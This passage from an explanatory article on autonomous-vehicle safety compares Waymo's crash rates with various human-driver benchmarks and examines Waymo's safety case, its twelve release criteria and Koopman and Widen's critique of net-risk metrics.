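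The San Francisco result probably understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo drove mostly in the city, but the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Scanlon and colleagues' benchmark for San Francisco County alone is 5.86, and Waymo's 1.56 would be 73 percent below that. California's missing damage-only crashes may also lower the human rate. Police there must send the state their injury reports, and Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is similar in all three larger cities, at 81 percent in Phoenix, 76 percent in San Francisco and 77 percent in Los Angeles. Those percentages are based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

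The results by crash type are even less certain. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher, based on three crashes, far too few to show a real difference.

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance. In September 2026 Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. It reported 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent fewer involving cyclists and 82 percent fewer involving motorcyclists.

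The overall reduction is 841 injury crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 185 and expected human drivers to have had about 1,026. Per million miles, that is 0.7 for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers, while IIHS found 0.3 and 1.5. Waymo's published studies add an estimate of unreported human crashes, and IIHS removed minor AV crashes, so it makes sense that both of Waymo's rates are higher. The percentage reduction is nearly the same in both analyses.

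Waymo also says at least 841 people avoided injury. The estimate assumes people would otherwise have driven the same number of miles, including those its cars drive empty.

### Which human driver?

Some critics accept the calculations but think the average human driver is the wrong comparison. Streetsblog USA made this complaint in its 2026 headline *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and hardly anyone would accept a robotaxi that drove like them.

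The usual defense of an average benchmark is that it shows how many crashes AVs would prevent if they replaced a cross-section of today's driving. Scanlon and colleagues accept that people also expect more of AVs, and borrow Fraade-Blanar's distinction between how people think an AV will behave, how it ought to behave and how it could. One possible stricter benchmark is the crash rate of a "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious" driver, which the transport researcher Noah Goodall has estimated using data from instrumented cars. Such a driver would need a crash rate 68 percent below average to match Waymo's in the IIHS study. That would be difficult because careful drivers still get hit by other people, but Teoh and colleagues did not test whether careful drivers achieve it.

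Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, sees the opposite double standard. In the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says people have expected AVs to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

RAND researchers pointed out in 2018 that comparing a new AV with the average American car, then about 12 years old, gives the AV credit for ordinary improvements in crash protection. A later study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's vehicles with newer human-driven cars that had features such as automatic emergency braking. According to the industry group NetChoice, the study found that Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Using newer cars largely answers the objection about vehicle age, but the study counts liability claims, so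 it leaves out crashes for which nobody held the insured vehicle responsible.

Like Waymo's cars, ride-hail drivers work in busy areas and late at night, so they might seem the fairest comparison. University of Michigan researchers followed a group made up mostly of such drivers for 5.6 million miles in San Francisco and found 64.9 crashes per million miles. That is several times higher than any of the city's rates in the benchmark table, so using it would make Waymo look far better. Scanlon and colleagues don't recommend simply substituting it, because it is unclear how minor a contact had to be for the Michigan researchers to exclude it.

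Some safety advocates say Waymo's data is incomplete, as Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Teoh and colleagues point out one gap, the lack of separate mileage figures for trips with and without passengers.

When a car is empty, a crash can injure fewer people, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved empty cars. Of those, 6 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with people on board, Waymo would have had about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and its rate would still be about two-thirds below the human rate. Empty cars therefore account for only part of the injury advantage, and they have no obvious effect on the total number of crashes.

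*Where ADS Crashes Differ* raises the possibility that AVs brake abruptly and so get hit from behind more often. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues gives little sign of this. After they removed minor contacts, rear-end crashes made up about 30 percent of the total for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human-driven cars, though with only 13 such crashes the difference could be due to chance.

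Waymo's greater use of low-speed streets is harder to account for. Nearly half of its crashes in the study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the latter. Leaving freeways out of the human data does not solve the problem, because many of the remaining roads are faster than the ones Waymo used. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not tell how much of the difference between Waymo and human drivers came from slower streets.

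All these comparisons also depend on company data. Federal rules require AV operators to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. The operators also write the crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, the recorded points of contact showed that the AV did the hitting in 26 crashes, but a language model that read the descriptions recognised only 7 of them. IIHS wants companies to report monthly mileage by location and wants limits on how much of a crash description they can withhold.

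Better crash reports would still leave out some bad driving. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told ABC7 San Francisco that the IIHS study missed events such as the traffic jam that Waymo's cars caused in the city on July 4, 2026. A stalled car that blocks a street without hitting anything does not appear in a crash rate.

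## Positive risk balance and absence of unreasonable risk

A fleet has a positive risk balance if it does less harm overall than comparable human driving. Comparing crash rates is one test of this. Waymo's safety case has a different goal, the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that the risk left after all safety measures is acceptable. A fleet can have a positive risk balance and still pose an unreasonable risk.

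In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) trace positive risk balance to a German government ethics commission in 2017. Under the commission's rules, licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If they do, the risks that technology cannot remove may be acceptable. German carmakers took up the idea, and a white paper from BMW Group, Volkswagen, Intel and other companies compares AVs with the average human driver. The rule doesn't specify how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate AVs four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

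The term "absence of unreasonable risk" comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics that defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the standard covers only malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working, and not software that works as designed but mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the second kind of failure. Engineers now widely apply the definition to automated driving as a whole, according to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), though the public may mean something else by "safe".

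European rules combine the two ideas. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and a 2022 EU regulation both define safety as absence of unreasonable risk but use human driving as the baseline for what is acceptable. It remains unclear how a developer should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

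Suppose, for example, that human drivers in a city kill 100 people over a certain distance, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 on foot. An automated fleet drives the same distance and kills 40 people in vehicles and 30 on foot. Total deaths fall by 30 percent, so the risk balance is positive, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. The balance would stay positive until pedestrian deaths reached 60, three times the human figure. In Waymo's reported record, injury crashes with pedestrians have fallen by more than injury crashes overall, but the total alone could not have ruled out a rise in pedestrian injuries.

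Francesca Favarò, the first author of Waymo's main papers on safety approval, wrote a paper in 2021 on how positive risk balance relates to absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò, Victor and colleagues (2023) cite it in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* for the view that a comparison with human crash rates can support a decision to deploy. They also warn that a company relying too heavily on such rates may overlook dangerous behaviour in particular situations. On this view, a positive risk balance is evidence for the absence of unreasonable risk but cannot replace it.

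US regulators already look at particular situations. Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA mostly enforces the idea through recalls of specific features. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that could roll through stop signs. A recall like that does not depend on whether the cars crash more often overall than other cars.

### Waymo's 2023 safety case

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explain how Waymo argues that its driverless ride-hailing service is free of unreasonable risk. The argument covers the whole service, including remote and roadside assistance. It divides hazards into three layers:

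- Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its equipment, such as a blind spot between sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to someone.
- Operational hazards come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into a car.

A remedy can come from a different layer than the hazard. For instance, if a parked truck blocks the sensors' view, the car can slow down.

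Waymo then sets acceptance criteria for each layer, each with a measure and a target. Favarò and her co-authors use five questions to look for gaps in the criteria for behavioural hazards: how badly someone could be hurt; whether the AV started the conflict or responded to it; whether it was obeying traffic rules, staying out of a conflict or avoiding a collision; whether the system was fully working; and whether the evidence concerns a single event or an overall rate. For example, if every test had the AV responding to someone else's mistake, the second question would show that nobody had checked how often the AV starts conflicts itself.

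The last question matters most for the difference between the two concepts. A car can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly do something dangerous at one junction. Studying single events can reveal the problem, but a handful of well-handled events is weak evidence of how often the car fails. Waymo therefore uses both kinds of evidence.

For each criterion, the safety case must show that the criterion is reasonable and provide credible evidence that the system meets it. Its writers also record the limitations of the evidence and the alternatives they rejected. This is partly a response to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who has warned that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. The 2023 paper describes the method but does not include the safety case itself, so readers cannot check the evidence.

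### The twelve criteria for a new release

The 2025 approval paper by Favarò and colleagues lists the criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version is ready.

| Criterion | What Waymo reviews |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes tests of its written requirements |
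| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity risk | Situations that could cause serious injuries |
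| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low" and the deadlines for dealing with them |
| Field safety | New problems that appear in service |

Some of these criteria measure driving, while others depend on whether staff have finished a task such as a hazard analysis. The impeded progress criterion covers events that crash rates don't capture, such as the July 4 traffic jam in San Francisco, which happened even though the criterion was in place.

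Waymo's collision avoidance testing compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of an attentive driver. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* says the model represents how such a driver would be expected to respond. Researchers fitted the model's response times to recordings of real people who met that description. Waymo puts the software and the model in the same conflict and rates the software as better, worse or equal based on whether it crashes and how likely an injury is. Waymo grades scenarios in groups, with a different passing score for each group.

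Waymo has also tested the model on the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulated conflicts, NIEON prevented 10 crashes and Waymo's software prevented 12. According to The Robot Report, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent and the software reduced it by 93 percent. Two crashes out of 16 is a small margin, but NIEON models an attentive driver, which is a stricter comparison than an average driver.

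A model of a good driver can also be wrong. In the *Drivership* paper, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe a comparison of two other models, both included in UN Regulation 157, with recorded human driving. One model reacted later than real drivers, and the other reacted earlier. Even if NIEON is accurate, the test that uses it covers only conflicts that someone else starts.

Predicted collision risk covers a wider range of crashes. A new release has no driverless miles of its own, so Waymo estimates its crash rate from earlier versions, supervised test drives and simulations, including simulations of test drives in which the safety driver took over. The simulator's accuracy is very important. Waymo's 2020 safety data, for example, covered more than six million miles and included 47 contacts, 29 of them simulated. Reviewers compare the predicted rates with a human benchmark at each level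 of severity, look for areas where the release is worse than its predecessors, and consider how sure they can be of the difference.

Of all the criteria, the fleet in the invented example is most likely to fail the one for vulnerable road users. Reviewers gather notable events involving people outside cars from all the other criteria, look for clusters, and consider how often the AV meets such people. They then judge whether its performance meets targets that depend on the setting. The judgement is qualitative, and the paper contains no requirement that each group be at least as safe as it would be around human drivers.

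For high-severity risk, Waymo lists situations that could cause serious injuries and predicts how the AV would perform in them, both when it starts a conflict and when it responds to one. It also tracks how quickly staff discover new situations. If they keep finding new ones, many more probably remain undiscovered, though a falling discovery rate could also mean that staff are looking in the same places. This process gives Waymo some evidence about rare disasters without waiting for deaths to accumulate.

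### Who approves a release

Each of Waymo's testing methods has an owner, who proposes targets before the evaluation and reports the results afterwards. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and recommends whether to approve the release. The Safety Board approves the targets and makes the final decision on the release.

The committee and the board weigh the twelve results together without a formula because, according to Favarò and colleagues, such different risks cannot currently be fully combined into one number. A single failing measure seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

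The board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's mileage or have the fleet do more of its driving in cities that Waymo knows well. A mileage cap limits the harm if the approval was a mistake, though it doesn't make a car safer per mile. After launch, staff compare the car's performance with the predictions and can suspend the service.

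The paper gives no numerical targets, and one criterion has "X%" where a threshold would go. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which measures to use. That is a fair reason not to propose an industry standard yet, but a weaker one for Waymo not to publish the targets it already uses. Without those targets, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the twelve criteria are strict or lenient.

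### Drivership and what drivers owe each other

The ISO definition depends on society's moral concepts but does not specify what they require of a driver. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues try to specify this with Drivership, their term for driving that meets the expectations road users have of one another. It extends roadmanship, which covers only safe driving, to include courtesy and local customs. Safety still comes first, so a safe but discourteous manoeuvre can be good Drivership, but an unsafe one cannot, even if it is courteous.

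They distinguish between empirical expectations, about what drivers will do, and normative expectations, about what drivers ought to do. They add "furtherance" expectations, about what drivers could do to make the roads better. After a minor collision on a freeway, for example, people might predict that one driver will flee and the other will stay in the lane, and might think that both ought to pull onto the shoulder. The drivers could do better by leaving the freeway before stopping, if both cars are still drivable, because this would reduce the chance of a second crash.

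Drivership is based on normative expectations that society widely shares and drivers can meet. NIEON is an example, because it represents how an attentive person should respond to danger rather than how the average person does. The paper also draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. The pedestrians in the invented example would have a strong reason to reject a principle based only on total deaths.

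This has a controversial consequence for safety approval. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues say a risk can still be reasonable if the AV drove properly, even if a serious crash results, because someone else may have caused the conflict and the AV may have made the outcome less severe. That judgment depends largely on what counts as proper driving, and people don't always agree. In one survey the paper cites, 19 percent of people thought hands-free phone calls while driving were dangerous, but 42 percent supported banning them. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want the public and policymakers to help settle such questions, but until that happens, developers have to choose which expectations to build in.

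### Koopman and Widen's objections to net risk

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. One of their concerns is risk transfer, in which average safety improves but a particular group faces more risk. They quote Noah Goodall's example of an AV that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall. They are also concerned about children, road workers, people with disabilities and people with darker skin.

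Waymo's criterion for vulnerable road users partly addresses this. It covers people on foot or on two wheels, but does not mention children or people with disabilities. An AV could therefore be safer for pedestrians as a whole but more dangerous for people in wheelchairs, and this could go undetected unless reviewers happened to notice the cluster.

Negligent driving is a separate problem, because a good record does not excuse a driver who runs a red light. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold a computer driver to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible. The criterion for rules of the road should reduce negligent driving, and collision avoidance testing covers the defensive driving that they also ask for. However, an internal review cannot settle who is liable when the car drives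 negligently.

They also want safety statistics to include crashes that were mostly someone else's fault. In one case based on a real robotaxi crash, an AV turned left across the path of a speeding car because that car was in a turn-only lane. But the car went straight, and the AV stopped in front of it. The other driver may have been more to blame, but a patient driver in the AV's place would have waited. Judging the AV only by whether it broke a rule would miss this. Reviewers assessing drivership could catch it if they expect drivers to allow for other people's mistakes, but could excuse it if they don't.

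Clusters of similar failures are harder to deal with. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a bad update, a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded phone network could affect hundreds at once. The usual calculations of how many miles a fleet must drive to demonstrate safety assume that crashes are independent. If one fault can cause ten crashes in an afternoon, those calculations overstate how reassuring a long record without such a fault is. Waymo's gradual rollouts help with bad updates, and field safety staff can stop the service. But gradual rollouts don't protect against a power cut that affects cars already running approved software, and none of the twelve criteria treats simultaneous failure as a separate risk.

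The criteria address equity least, and none of them measures which residents bear the risk. Koopman and Widen ask whether companies should test unproven cars in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, where injured residents may receive less compensation. They also object to companies using test drivers to take the blame. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver received probation under a plea deal, while the company settled with the family and faced no criminal charges. Waymo's board decides how to divide miles between cities and, according to the approval paper, does not do so to disfavour any of them.

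Waymo employees propose the targets, run the tests, write the safety case and approve the release. The people who write the safety case did not develop the methods, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. These checks may well catch honest mistakes, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to launch. In 2021, Waymo proposed that US regulation should begin with developers certifying their own safety cases. Koopman and Widen want companies to follow the industry's consensus safety standards, which the United States has not historically required of carmakers.
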